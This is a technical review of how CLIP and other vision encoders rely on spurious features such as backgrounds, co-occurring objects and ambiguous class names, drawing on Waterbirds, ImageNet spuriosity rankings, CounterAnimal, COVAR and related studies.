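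They first tested how well a linear layer could predict attributes from CLIP's image embeddings. They used DFR to train the layer on a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 for 29 CelebA attributes that are unevenly distributed between men and women. The attributes ranged from narrow eyes and straight hair to glasses and hats. WGA was above 75% for more than 25 of them and above 95% for the five easiest. Because the encoder was frozen, it is clear which embeddings DFR used here. But the experiment included no encoder without language supervision, so it can't show that training on captions is the reason for the good results.

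To test the text encoder, Dai and Joshi compared prompts with photographs that did not show the object named in the prompt. "A photo of a camel" was more similar to deserts without camels than to pastures, and "a photo of a cow" was more similar to pastures without cows. The same pattern held for polar bears with glaciers and pandas with bamboo forests, but the prompt for a dog showed no such difference between forests and deserts.

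They conclude that CLIP's text embeddings contain context that the words don't mention. The image-text similarities alone don't prove this, because they depend on both encoders. The text embedding of "camel" may contain information about deserts, or the image embedding of an empty desert may contain information about camels, perhaps because many captions of desert photographs mention them. Either would raise the score for "camel" when the background is a desert.

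On Waterbirds, the prompts are also at a disadvantage unrelated to context, because only a trained classifier can learn the dataset's odd and wrong labels. Some of the 40-point gap between CLIP's zero-shot WGA of 51.3% and its DFR score of 91.3% must therefore come from learning how the dataset defines its classes. The linear probe also learned from these labels but gained only 10 points, which suggests that breaking the correlation contributed more to DFR's gain.

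### CLIP beside encoders trained on labels or on images alone

The next table compares the CLIP results with those of other encoders. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tested three frozen encoders in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, and Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR to two encoders never trained on Waterbirds. All figures are WGA on Waterbirds in percent. "Biased data" means the normal training set, in which 95% of images have matching backgrounds, and "balanced data" means images without the correlation.

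| Encoder | Pretraining | Biased data | Balanced data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | web images with captions | 61.6 | 91.3 | Zaazou and Thomas, 2026 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-W | web images with captions | 57.1 | 91.3 | Zaazou and Thomas, 2026 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | web images with captions | 67.4 | 92.2 | Zaazou and Thomas, 2026 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels, 1,000 classes | 60.2 | 82.9 | Darbinyan and colleagues, 2023 |
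| RegNetY | hashtags, then ImageNet labels | 83.5 | 94.1 | Darbinyan and colleagues, 2023 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | images alone | 88.5 | 94.6 | Darbinyan and colleagues, 2023 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels, 1,000 classes | – | 88.2 | Izmailov and colleagues, 2022 |
| ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet labels, about 22,000 classes | – | 94.0 | Izmailov and colleagues, 2022 |

On balanced data, CLIP and SigLIP 2 score a few points above the ResNet-50 and a few points below the best label-trained and image-only encoders. The method of fitting the classifier matters about as much as the encoder. ResNet-50 scores 82.9% in one paper and 88.2% in another, although both describe its pretraining in the same way. Darbinyan and colleagues fitted one classifier without regularisation to parts of the test set, using about as many images as the normal training set has. DFR averages ten classifiers, each fitted to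 a few hundred balanced images. A three-point gap between CLIP and another encoder is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the encoders unless the classifiers were fitted in the same way.

The ConvNeXt results are the closest match in architecture, and the label-trained network beats CLIP by 2.7 points. But its labels gave it an advantage, because the larger ImageNet includes many of the bird types in Waterbirds as classes, so the network had already learned to tell them apart. Izmailov and colleagues note this overlap and warn against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning because of it. Bird labels don't fully explain the strength of this pretraining, though, since a still larger ConvNeXt pretrained the same way reached 88.3% on hair color in CelebA, and its encoder was not trained on that dataset.

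On biased data the encoders are much further apart. DINOv2 leads CLIP ViT-B/16 by 27 points, and it loses only 6 points compared with balanced data, whereas CLIP loses about 30. In terms of the toy embedding, both encoders contain the bird signal, but DINOv2's seems to be stronger relative to the background. The ResNet-50 does about as badly as CLIP, so a weak signal is not peculiar to language supervision. (RegNetY is hard to place in this comparison, because hashtags are themselves a simple kind of text.)

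How the probes were fitted may explain part of the difference. Darbinyan and colleagues used L-BFGS, an optimiser that works on the whole training set at once, without regularisation. Zaazou and Thomas used 30 passes of AdamW, a form of stochastic gradient descent. Darbinyan and colleagues warn that stochastic methods can reach drastically different solutions, some with a higher WGA. The size of the encoder and the type of classifier matter too. The small network that Wu and Cai trained on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings had a WGA of 78.4%, which would reduce DINOv2's lead to 10 points.

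Zaazou and Thomas also compared how the encoders combine an object with its background, this time with one method for all of them and similar architectures. They pasted objects onto backgrounds to make 300,000 pictures and embedded the object, the background and the combined picture separately. With $v_a$, $v_b$ and $v_{ab}$ for these three embeddings, all of length one, their additivity score is

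$$S=\frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert_2}$$

A score of 1 means the embedding of the scene points in the same direction as the sum of its parts. Among base-size Vision Transformers, SigLIP 2 averaged 0.91 and CLIP averaged 0.82, compared with 0.72 and 0.75 for two label-trained encoders. DINOv2 averaged 0.66, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, averaged 0.73. Among ConvNeXts, CLIP also scored higher than the label-trained and image-only encoders.

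High additivity is consistent with DFR's success on CLIP. If a scene's embedding is roughly a bird vector plus a background vector, a linear classifier can cancel the background with weights orthogonal to it. But the additivity score doesn't measure the size of the background vector, which determines how a probe trained on biased data behaves.

The score also depends on how similar an encoder's embeddings are to each other in general. If any two unrelated images had a cosine similarity of $\rho$, three unrelated images would score $2\rho/\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, which is 0.76 for $\rho=0.7$. Zaazou and Thomas note that the embeddings of natural images occupy a narrow cone. Some of CLIP's higher score may come from this general similarity rather than from how CLIP represents objects and backgrounds.

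### What happens when a linear head learns from ImageNet

Waterbirds has two classes and one spurious feature. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) looked for spurious features across all of ImageNet and compared 89 models on them. To find these features, they used a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which makes its internal features easier to interpret. For each class, they took the five features that contributed most to the prediction, and human annotators judged whether each one showed the object or something else. Of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 were spurious, such as rippling water for otters, and they affected 357 classes.

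The spuriosity of an image $x$ in class $c$ is the average activation of that class's spurious features, after standardising each one within the class:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x,c)=\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $S(c)$ is the set of spurious features, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. The value is high for an otter in a river and low for an otter on grass. Wang and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and the ten lowest-ranked validation images per class. Every model's accuracy was 10 to 30 points lower on the low-ranked images.

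To compare models of different overall quality, they fitted a line $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the low-ranked images from accuracy on the high-ranked ones. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above this line:

$$\text{ER}=\text{acc}_{\text{low}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{high}})$$

Zero-shot CLIP models had the highest effective robustness of all. When Wang and colleagues used CLIP models with a linear head trained on ImageNet on top of the fixed image encoder, it dropped significantly. (One sentence in the paper's introduction calls CLIP the most biased model, but the detailed results contradict it.)

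Both classifiers used the same embeddings, so CLIP's advantage can't come from the image encoder alone. Training the new head put weight on features that correlate with the classes in ImageNet, as training a probe does on Waterbirds. If the embeddings had contained no usable background information, the encoder would have stayed robust under any linear head.

This ranking may favor zero-shot CLIP because the spurious features came from a network trained on ImageNet. They are therefore features that help predict ImageNet labels, which CLIP's text encoder never learned from. The ranking would miss any shortcut that CLIP learned from web captions but the ImageNet network did not use, so tests built around CLIP's own failures, such as CounterAnimal, can rank the models differently.

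A different measurement from the same year, by some of the same researchers, was less favorable to CLIP. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) used masks to add noise to core or spurious image regions and measured how much accuracy fell. Among 42 models, they found zero-shot CLIP transformers "highly susceptible to spurious features". They also found transformers in general more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks, so the architecture may account for part of the result.

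The two studies can both be right because they test different things. An otter on grass is a natural image that lacks the usual cue. An otter surrounded by noise is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in accuracy may come from the loss of the cue or from the strangeness of the noise. The ranking of natural images is therefore better evidence of how a model handles unusual but real surroundings.

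### Language, images and architecture

Every comparison between CLIP and another encoder in this section changes more than the supervision. CLIP was trained on web images, the ResNet-50 on ImageNet and DINOv2 on a third collection. The architectures also differ, although that may matter less. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds in 2022 and saw no qualitative difference between Vision Transformers and convolutional networks. They also found that WGA after DFR rose almost linearly with accuracy on data like the training set. A CLIP encoder could therefore score well on balanced data because it is a good encoder overall, rather than because of its language supervision.

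The same study did compare other kinds of supervision while holding architecture and images constant. It pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet either with labels or with one of three methods that use only the images, fine-tuned each version on the task, and applied DFR. Labels gave the best results, but the image-only methods came close, so class labels are not essential for learning core features that a linear classifier can use. Adding a ResNet-50 trained on captions of the same ImageNet images would extend this comparison to language supervision.

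*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) tested models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with their original titles, descriptions and tags from the web. The tests used five variants of ImageNet, including sketches and unusual views of objects, rather than group benchmarks. Ordinary zero-shot CLIP models were much more robust to these changes than label-trained models, but the models trained on ImageNet-Captions had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy. Training on captions was therefore not enough to make the models robust, and the wider range of web images is the more likely source of CLIP's robustness.

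Crabbé and colleagues counted the distinct concepts each encoder represents and found high numbers in all the robust zero-shot CLIP models, but also in the fragile ones trained on ImageNet-Captions. They suggest that language supervision enriches an encoder with concepts that people have words for. These include backgrounds such as "lake" and "forest" as well as objects such as "gull", so a richer embedding gives a linear classifier more spurious features to rely on as well as more core features.

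## Do unusual backgrounds hurt CLIP more than ImageNet-trained models?

*Spuriosity Rankings* took its spurious features from a network trained on ImageNet. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) based its test, CounterAnimal, on the errors of a CLIP model. CLIP models mostly lose more accuracy on its unusual backgrounds than models trained on ImageNet's class labels do. A second version of CounterAnimal, with newly chosen backgrounds, largely reverses the ranking.

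### Building CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues built the dataset in four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, for animal names from ImageNet's class list and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs for each.
2. They removed unsuitable photographs by hand, such as those that showed the wrong animal or in which the animal was mostly hidden or too small.
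3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph by hand with one of 14 words, such as "water", "snow", "grass" or "human", and left out photographs that were hard to label.
4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. For each class, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest accuracy the hard group. They kept only classes in which accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds.

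The resulting dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. In the main test, a model classifies each photograph into one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For CLIP, the prompt for each class is "A photo of" followed by the class name. The overall score is the average of the 45 class accuracies, so classes with many photographs don't dominate.

The table shows some classes with the accuracy of the CLIP model from step 4, in percent.

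| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice bear | snow | 97.6 | grass | 70.9 |
| vulture | sky | 87.8 | tree | 41.8 |
| flamingo | water | 79.7 | sky | 55.5 |
| dung beetle | earth | 56.9 | human hand | 17.0 |
| whiptail lizard | earth | 60.6 | human | 4.0 |
| water snake | water | 68.9 | ground | 1.2 |

Step 4 selected the backgrounds by accuracy, not by how common they are. But the project's website, which has the paper's earlier title, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, calls the two groups "common" and "counter", and *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses the photographs, describes the groups as animals in typical and uncommon surroundings.

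Wang and colleagues checked afterwards whether the easy backgrounds are also the more common ones. They searched LAION-5B, a larger collection of web images, and counted backgrounds among the 100 closest matches for each class name. The easy background was more frequent in 36 of the 44 classes they list. One exception is the arctic fox, with 23 pictures on snow and 26 on grass. The closest matches are not a random sample, but the labels "common" and "uncommon" seem to fit most classes.

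Frequency doesn't predict the size of the drop very well, though. The search found 34 water snakes in water and 29 on the ground, but accuracy on the ground is almost zero. The word "water" in the class name may contribute to this, as it may for "waterbird".

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

All 28 CLIP models in the 2024 paper did worse on the hard photographs. Their drops ranged from 6.6 to 30.2 points and averaged 17.1. The 15 ImageNet models dropped by 7.7 to 20.3 points and averaged 14.0. Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust to the spurious features in CounterAnimal.

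These averages mix very different networks, from AlexNet to recent Vision Transformers, and more accurate models tend to have smaller drops. For a fairer comparison, the next table shows four pairs of models with about the same accuracy on the easy photographs. DataComp and DFN are collections of image-text pairs filtered strictly for quality. The last three columns refer to CounterAnimal-I, the version with the new choice of backgrounds. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

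| Model | Training | Easy | Hard | Drop | Easy (I) | Hard (I) | Drop (I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 89.9 | 77.2 | 12.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 88.9 | 77.1 | 11.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 85.1 | 66.6 | 18.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 | 83.4 | 68.8 | 14.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 80.7 | 53.0 | 27.7 |
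| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 78.9 | 63.1 | 15.8 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet labels | 73.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 | 73.8 | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 73.5 | 56.6 | 17.1 |

On the original photographs, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 beats the DFN model with the same architecture by 4.4 points on the hard group. ConvNeXt-L leads the DataComp model by only 1.6 points, and the other two pairs are practically tied. (Each hard score has a standard error of about 0.5 to 0.7 points.)

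The best-scoring model is a CLIP model, a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN data with larger input images. It scored 90.2% on the easy photographs and 83.7% on the hard ones, higher than every ImageNet model on both. So ImageNet models tend to have an advantage on CounterAnimal, but there are clear exceptions.

Architecture can matter as much as the kind of supervision. In one example from 2022, Singla and colleagues added noise to a background feature in pictures of loggerhead turtles, an animal also included in CounterAnimal. Accuracy fell by 74 points for a label-trained ResNet-50 and by 31 points for a label-trained ViT-B/32, with CLIP ViT-B/32 in between at 54 points.

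Wang and colleagues also tested MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, two older chat models that connect a CLIP image encoder to a language model. To save computing time, they had each model choose among only 20 easily confused classes. The drops were 8.3 points for MiniGPT-4 and 10.0 for LLaVA, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 in the same test. (These CLIP figures come from the appendix, because the paper's main table repeats the results for 1,000 classes.)

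However, the chat models' smaller drops in accuracy are not evidence of greater robustness, because these models had less accuracy to lose. LLaVA got only 40.1% of the easy photographs right and lost a quarter of that on the hard ones, whereas CLIP lost about a sixth of its 86.4%.

### How the choice of backgrounds favours one kind of model

Selecting backgrounds by a model's accuracy exaggerates that model's drop, partly because of chance. If CLIP's true accuracy on some animal were 60% on each of four backgrounds, with 130 photographs of each, sampling noise alone would put the best background about 9 points above the worst, enough to pass the 5-point threshold.

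The selection would favour other kinds of model even without noise. Let $\Delta_A$ be the difference in accuracy between two backgrounds for the model used in the selection, and $\Delta_B$ the difference for another model. If these differences follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, then

$$E[\Delta_B\mid\Delta_A]=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}\,\Delta_A$$

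Suppose two models depend on backgrounds equally strongly, so $\sigma_A=\sigma_B$, and the first has a drop of 30 points. The second model's expected drop is then 24 points if it is similar to the first ($\rho=0.8$) and 15 points if it is less similar ($\rho=0.5$). The 15-point drop is smaller only because the less similar model has trouble with different backgrounds than the first model does.

These are roughly the drops on CounterAnimal. The CLIP model used in the selection drops 30.2 points. Models with the same architecture drop 24.2 points when trained on LAION-2B and 15.5 when trained with ImageNet labels. The correlations in the example are invented, so the match doesn't prove that selection explains the whole difference, but selection could produce a difference of this size.

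Wang and colleagues wanted a test that targets CLIP, so they accepted the bias towards it. Because of this bias, they left out ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M when they studied the effects of model size and training data.

Their Appendix E presents CounterAnimal-I, a version of the dataset with some different backgrounds. For example, the hard background for ostriches changed from water to rock, while both vulture backgrounds stayed the same. The "I" presumably stands for ImageNet, and they probably used the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to select the backgrounds. The ResNet-50's drop rose from 15.4 points on the original to 27.7 on CounterAnimal-I, where it was the largest of any model, just as the LAION-400M ViT-B/32 had the largest drop on the original.

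That CLIP model no longer stands out on CounterAnimal-I, where its drop of 19.7 points is almost the same as for the ViT-B/32 models trained on OpenAI's data, LAION-2B or DataComp. The average drop over all 28 CLIP models fell only slightly, from 17.1 to 15.7 points, but the average over the 15 ImageNet models rose from 14.0 to 21.9.

Among models with similar accuracy on the easy group, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 is now 2.1 points behind the DFN model on the hard group instead of 4.4 points ahead. ConvNeXt-L is level with the DataComp model, and ResNet-50 and VGG-11 are each about 10 points behind their CLIP counterparts.

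Wang and colleagues take the second version as evidence that their procedure can find spurious features in any model. But it also means that the comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models depends on which model's errors they use to select the backgrounds. One could avoid favouring either kind of model by selecting backgrounds without using any model's accuracy, for example by counting how often each background appears with the animal in independent photographs.

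### Class names and prompts

An ImageNet model has also learned these 1,000 classes from labelled examples, whereas CLIP has to match a photograph to a name such as "ice bear", an unusual name for the polar bear that mentions its usual surroundings. Some names work badly on any background. The CLIP model used in the selection recognised only 18% of minks on grass, their easy background, and none in water.

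*From What to How* (2025), a study of the internal features of CLIP models, separates problems with class names from problems with backgrounds. It found more than 220 failures on ImageNet classes, with causes ranging from ambiguous names such as "crane" to misleading visual cues. CLIP was better than linear classifiers at telling images of a class from images that contained its spurious features but not the class itself. It was much worse than they were when a class name was ambiguous or the picture contained misleading text.

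Much of the ImageNet models' advantage on CounterAnimal comes from the wording of the prompt. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with the average of OpenAI's 80 prompt templates. The DFN ViT-B/16 then scored 85.2% on the easy photographs and 74.3% on the hard ones, so the ImageNet ViT-B/16's lead over it on the hard photographs shrank from 4.4 points to 0.7. ConvNeXt-L's lead over the DataComp model shrank from 1.6 points to 0.3.

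With the new prompts, the LAION-400M ViT-B/32's drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points, and Wang and colleagues concluded that their selection had mainly overfitted to the original prompt. They maintain that ImageNet models still generally do better. This holds for some models even when accuracy on the easy photographs is equal. For example, the LAION-2B ViT-L/14 remains about 3 points behind the ImageNet ViT-L/16 on the hard photographs. But the best-matched pairs above are now practically tied, even on the version of CounterAnimal that favours ImageNet models.

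### What happens when the background is gone

The two groups of photographs may differ in more than the background. For instance, a flamingo against the sky is usually flying, while a flamingo in water is usually standing. If such differences make the hard photographs harder to classify, accuracy will drop even in a model that ignores backgrounds.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by removing the background. They used a segmentation network to divide each picture into regions. For each region, they painted the rest of the picture grey, cropped around the region, enlarged the crop to the original size and gave it to CLIP.

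This produces several candidate pictures, and the method must pick the one that shows the animal. One version picks the picture for which CLIP gives the true class the highest probability. Because this requires knowing the true class, it is useful for analysis but not as a classifier. Another version picks the picture with the highest average confidence across five CLIP models, whatever class they predict.

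The table shows results for CLIP ViT-L/14. It gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) for Waterbirds and UrbanCars, average accuracy for ImageNet-9, and the accuracy gap between the easy and hard groups for CounterAnimal, where a smaller gap is better. The ImageNet-9 images here show objects pasted onto backgrounds from other classes.

| Input to CLIP | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-9 | CounterAnimal gap |
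|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole picture | 83.6 | 87.2 | 91.9 | 15.0 |
| one region, selected without the label | 86.8 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 8.8 |
| one region, selected with the label | 96.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 8.5 |

Removing the background raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 96.0%, but on CounterAnimal it still leaves a gap of 8.5 points between the easy and hard photographs, more than half of the original gap. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs are about 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than the background, and that the background may not be the main reason for the drop in accuracy.

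The gap is almost the same without the true labels. Using them could have distorted this result, for example by favouring a patch of water in a picture of a waterbird. In a sample of 100 Waterbirds images, however, the version with labels chose something other than the bird only five times, and perfect masks would have raised WGA only slightly, to 96.7%.

The method may overstate the effect of the background because it also enlarges the animal. If animals are smaller in the hard photographs, some of the improvement comes from the crop. On the other hand, the segmentation may be worse for animals among branches than for animals on snow, which would leave a gap unrelated to the animals themselves.

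Rubinstein and colleagues ran a similar test with AlphaCLIP, a variant of CLIP that takes as input the whole picture and a mask marking the object. The mask raised accuracy from 79.0% to 84.4% on the easy photographs and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the hard ones, so the gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence that the background is not a cause, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background.

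Appendix A extends the grey-background test to the CLIP models in the original CounterAnimal study. Every model still had a gap of more than 5 points after masking. Masking made almost no difference to the gaps for the DataComp ViT-L/14 and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN data, which remained at about 10 and 6 points. The original drops of these two models are therefore poor evidence that they rely on backgrounds. Repeating the test with ImageNet models would show how much of the difference between CLIP and ImageNet models comes from backgrounds.

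The worst-group accuracy of 83.6% on whole Waterbirds images is far above the earlier zero-shot results for ViT-L/14. This is probably because Rubinstein and colleagues matched each image to a species name and used that species' class, instead of writing one prompt per class.

### Which errors come from the background?

Another way to examine CounterAnimal is to ask, for each wrong answer, which part of the picture led to it. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, developed a method for this that needs no training. It groups the patches of a picture into clusters with similar embeddings, such as the animal's head or the grass. It then stops CLIP's attention layers from using one cluster at a time and measures how much the similarity to a given text falls. If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity without cluster $k$, the importance of the cluster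 is

$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

For wrong predictions, they computed these importances with the text of the predicted class. They then used masks from a segmentation model to check whether the important regions overlapped more with the animal or with the background. If the overlap with the animal was greater, they used GPT-4o to judge whether the predicted and true classes looked alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do.

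CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. In about 60% of all errors, CLIP confused similar-looking classes. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that differences in accuracy are a poor measure of reliance on backgrounds. Correct answers can also depend on the background, as when CLIP recognised a water ouzel from the water around it.

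The two percentages are shares of the errors, and the hard group has more errors. Errors due to the background occur on about 2.0% of all photographs in the easy group and 3.4% in the hard group. By this measure, backgrounds account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups, or about a tenth.

This is probably an underestimate, because the method explains why a picture resembles the predicted class, while a classification depends on the margin between two classes. Suppose a polar bear on grass has a similarity of 0.26 with "brown bear" and 0.25 with "ice bear", and that replacing the grass with snow would reverse the order. The background caused this error, but the bear's shape may account for most of the 0.26, so the method would attribute the error to the animal and record a confusion between similar classes.

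Masking the background removed 6.5 of 15.0 points for ViT-L/14, or about two fifths. The true share may therefore be between a tenth and two fifths, but the two studies used different CLIP models, and the masking result includes the effect of cropping.

Many errors in the original study also seem to be near misses. The drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 shrinks from 15.1 to 2.9 points if a prediction counts as correct whenever the right class is in the model's top five. On the hard photographs, the top five include the right class 93% of the time. An unusual background, pose or viewpoint may therefore be enough to change how CLIP ranks a few similar animals.

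### The same objects on twenty backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a benchmark that changes one visual factor at a time. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes, including animals and vehicles. They then used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different surroundings, such as beaches, railway tracks and kitchens, which gave 33,000 pictures. They made 11 more versions of each by changing properties like the object's size, position or orientation, for a total of 396,000 pictures.

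CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the 33,000 pictures with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. The drop was close to zero for a few classes and more than 50 points for others. Some of it may come from the editing, which can distort the object or leave visible artefacts. The classes with almost no drop suggest that editing alone doesn't always reduce accuracy, but a better control would have included pictures edited to show typical backgrounds.

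Backgrounds caused 15.6% of the errors, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal. The share was even higher when the object was small. The table shows results, in percent, for six of the 18 models that Agarwal and colleagues tested. "Background errors" is the share of all errors that were due to the background.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background errors | Accuracy, resized objects | Background errors |
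|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 22.1 | 38.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 33.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 50.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DataComp | 55.7 | 14.2 | 27.2 | 30.5 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32, WebLI | 54.8 | 36.0 | 25.6 | 45.7 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels, DFN | 65.2 | 15.9 | 39.3 | 30.4 |

The share of pictures that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 misclassifies because of the background rises from about 7% to about 25% when the object changes size. A small object gives CLIP less detail, so the surroundings have more influence. Changes of viewpoint also lower accuracy sharply, but the share of background errors stays about the same for most models. CounterAnimal could not have revealed the effect of object size, because it excludes photographs in which the animal is small.

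Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. With DataComp training, ViT-B/16 does have a much lower share of background errors than ViT-B/32. But OpenAI's two models have similar shares on the new backgrounds, and ViT-B/32's is slightly lower. Smaller patches help both pairs only when the objects change size.

All 18 models in COVAR were trained on images and text, so it does not show whether unusual backgrounds would hurt ImageNet-trained models less. ImageNet-trained models would have an advantage in such a comparison because COVAR's objects come from ImageNet photographs. If the models were trained on those same photographs, the comparison would need new pictures of the same classes.

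## Which other shortcuts does CLIP take?

Backgrounds explain only part of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal. CLIP models also rely on objects that often appear with a class, words visible in the image, and faint traces left by the camera, and they confuse classes whose names have more than one meaning. Networks trained on class labels also rely on accompanying objects and camera traces. Errors from visible words and ambiguous names arise mostly when a text prompt defines the class, so language supervision probably causes them.

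### Objects that accompany the class

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, searched ImageNet for objects that affect the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP RN50. They ran an object detector on the training images with a long list of object names, leaving out objects that are ImageNet classes themselves. For each class $c$ and object $s$, they computed the difference in accuracy between pictures with and without the object:

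$$\delta(c,s)=\text{acc}(c\mid s\text{ present})-\text{acc}(c\mid s\text{ absent})$$

They then manually inspected the objects with the largest differences, because a large difference doesn't always mean a feature is spurious. For example, a model may do worse on taxis that aren't yellow, although the color is a legitimate clue. The table shows the spurious objects they identified.

| Class | Accuracy difference (points) | Accompanying object | Class CLIP confuses it with |
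|---|---|---|---|
| baby pacifier | 62.1 | baby | water bottle |
| can opener | 45.2 | can | letter opener |
| eraser | 18.5 | hand | pencil case |
| whistle | 15.2 | ring | padlock |
| pencil sharpener | 8.4 | pencil | pencil case |

In the validation set, CLIP recognised every pacifier pictured with a baby but only 30.8% of the others, a difference of 69.2 points. Yang and colleagues also give a difference of 69.1 points in their text. The class has only 50 validation images, so the 30.8% is probably 8 out of 26, with a standard error of about 9 points. The effect is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain.

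Pictures without a baby may differ in other ways, such as including more product photographs. However, heat maps of the image regions that most influenced CLIP's prediction often highlighted the baby's face instead of the pacifier, which supports the idea that CLIP uses the baby as a cue.

Three of the five class names, "baby pacifier", "can opener" and "pencil sharpener", contain the name of the accompanying object. The text embedding of "baby pacifier" probably resembles that of "baby", so a pacifier on a table matches only part of the prompt. Repeating the test with the prompt "pacifier" would show how much of the 62 points comes from the name. Class names can't explain the effects of hands on erasers or rings on whistles, which are much smaller than the two largest differences in the table.

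Label-trained networks have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 that recognised 55% of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, but only 24% of those without a collar. In 2022, Singla and colleagues found spurious features in a label-trained network, including separate objects as well as backgrounds. For 15 ImageNet classes, the five most important features were all spurious. Networks can therefore learn this kind of shortcut without language supervision, though a class name that mentions the object may strengthen it. Neither study ran the same search on image-only encoders.

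### Tracing wrong answers to parts of the embedding

*From What to How* (2025) compared several kinds of failure within the same CLIP models. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite CLIP's internal vector $h$ for an image as a sum of a few components:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction that ideally stands for one concept, such as "watermark", and $a_i$ measures how strongly the image activates it. The autoencoder had 30,000 components, and at most 64 were active for any image.

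The relevance of component $j$ is the amount by which the similarity $y$ between the image and a prompt would fall without it. The method estimates this from the gradient, which is faster than removing the components one at a time:

$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Removing the ten most relevant components in order reduced the similarity much faster than removing active components at random, so the estimates reflect what influences CLIP's output.

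They looked for failures in CLIP ViT-B/16 as follows:

1. For each ImageNet class, they measured how relevant each component usually is in pictures of that class.
2. They collected pictures of other classes that had a high similarity with the class name.
3. They flagged any component whose relevance in those pictures was more than three standard deviations above its usual value.
4. They inspected the flagged components by hand.

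For "crane", meaning the bird, this search finds pictures of construction machines, because components for machinery contribute far more to the similarity in those pictures than in pictures of birds. The final list has 76 failures from words with several meanings, 78 from compound nouns, 21 from text in the picture and 57 from spurious visual cues. These counts don't measure how often CLIP makes each kind of mistake.

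The researchers then tested how well several CLIP models separated true pictures of a class from the misleading ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true picture scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one. They compared text prompts with linear classifiers fitted to labelled ImageNet pictures, using the same image embeddings for both. Prompts did better than linear classifiers only on the spurious visual cues. Larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones.

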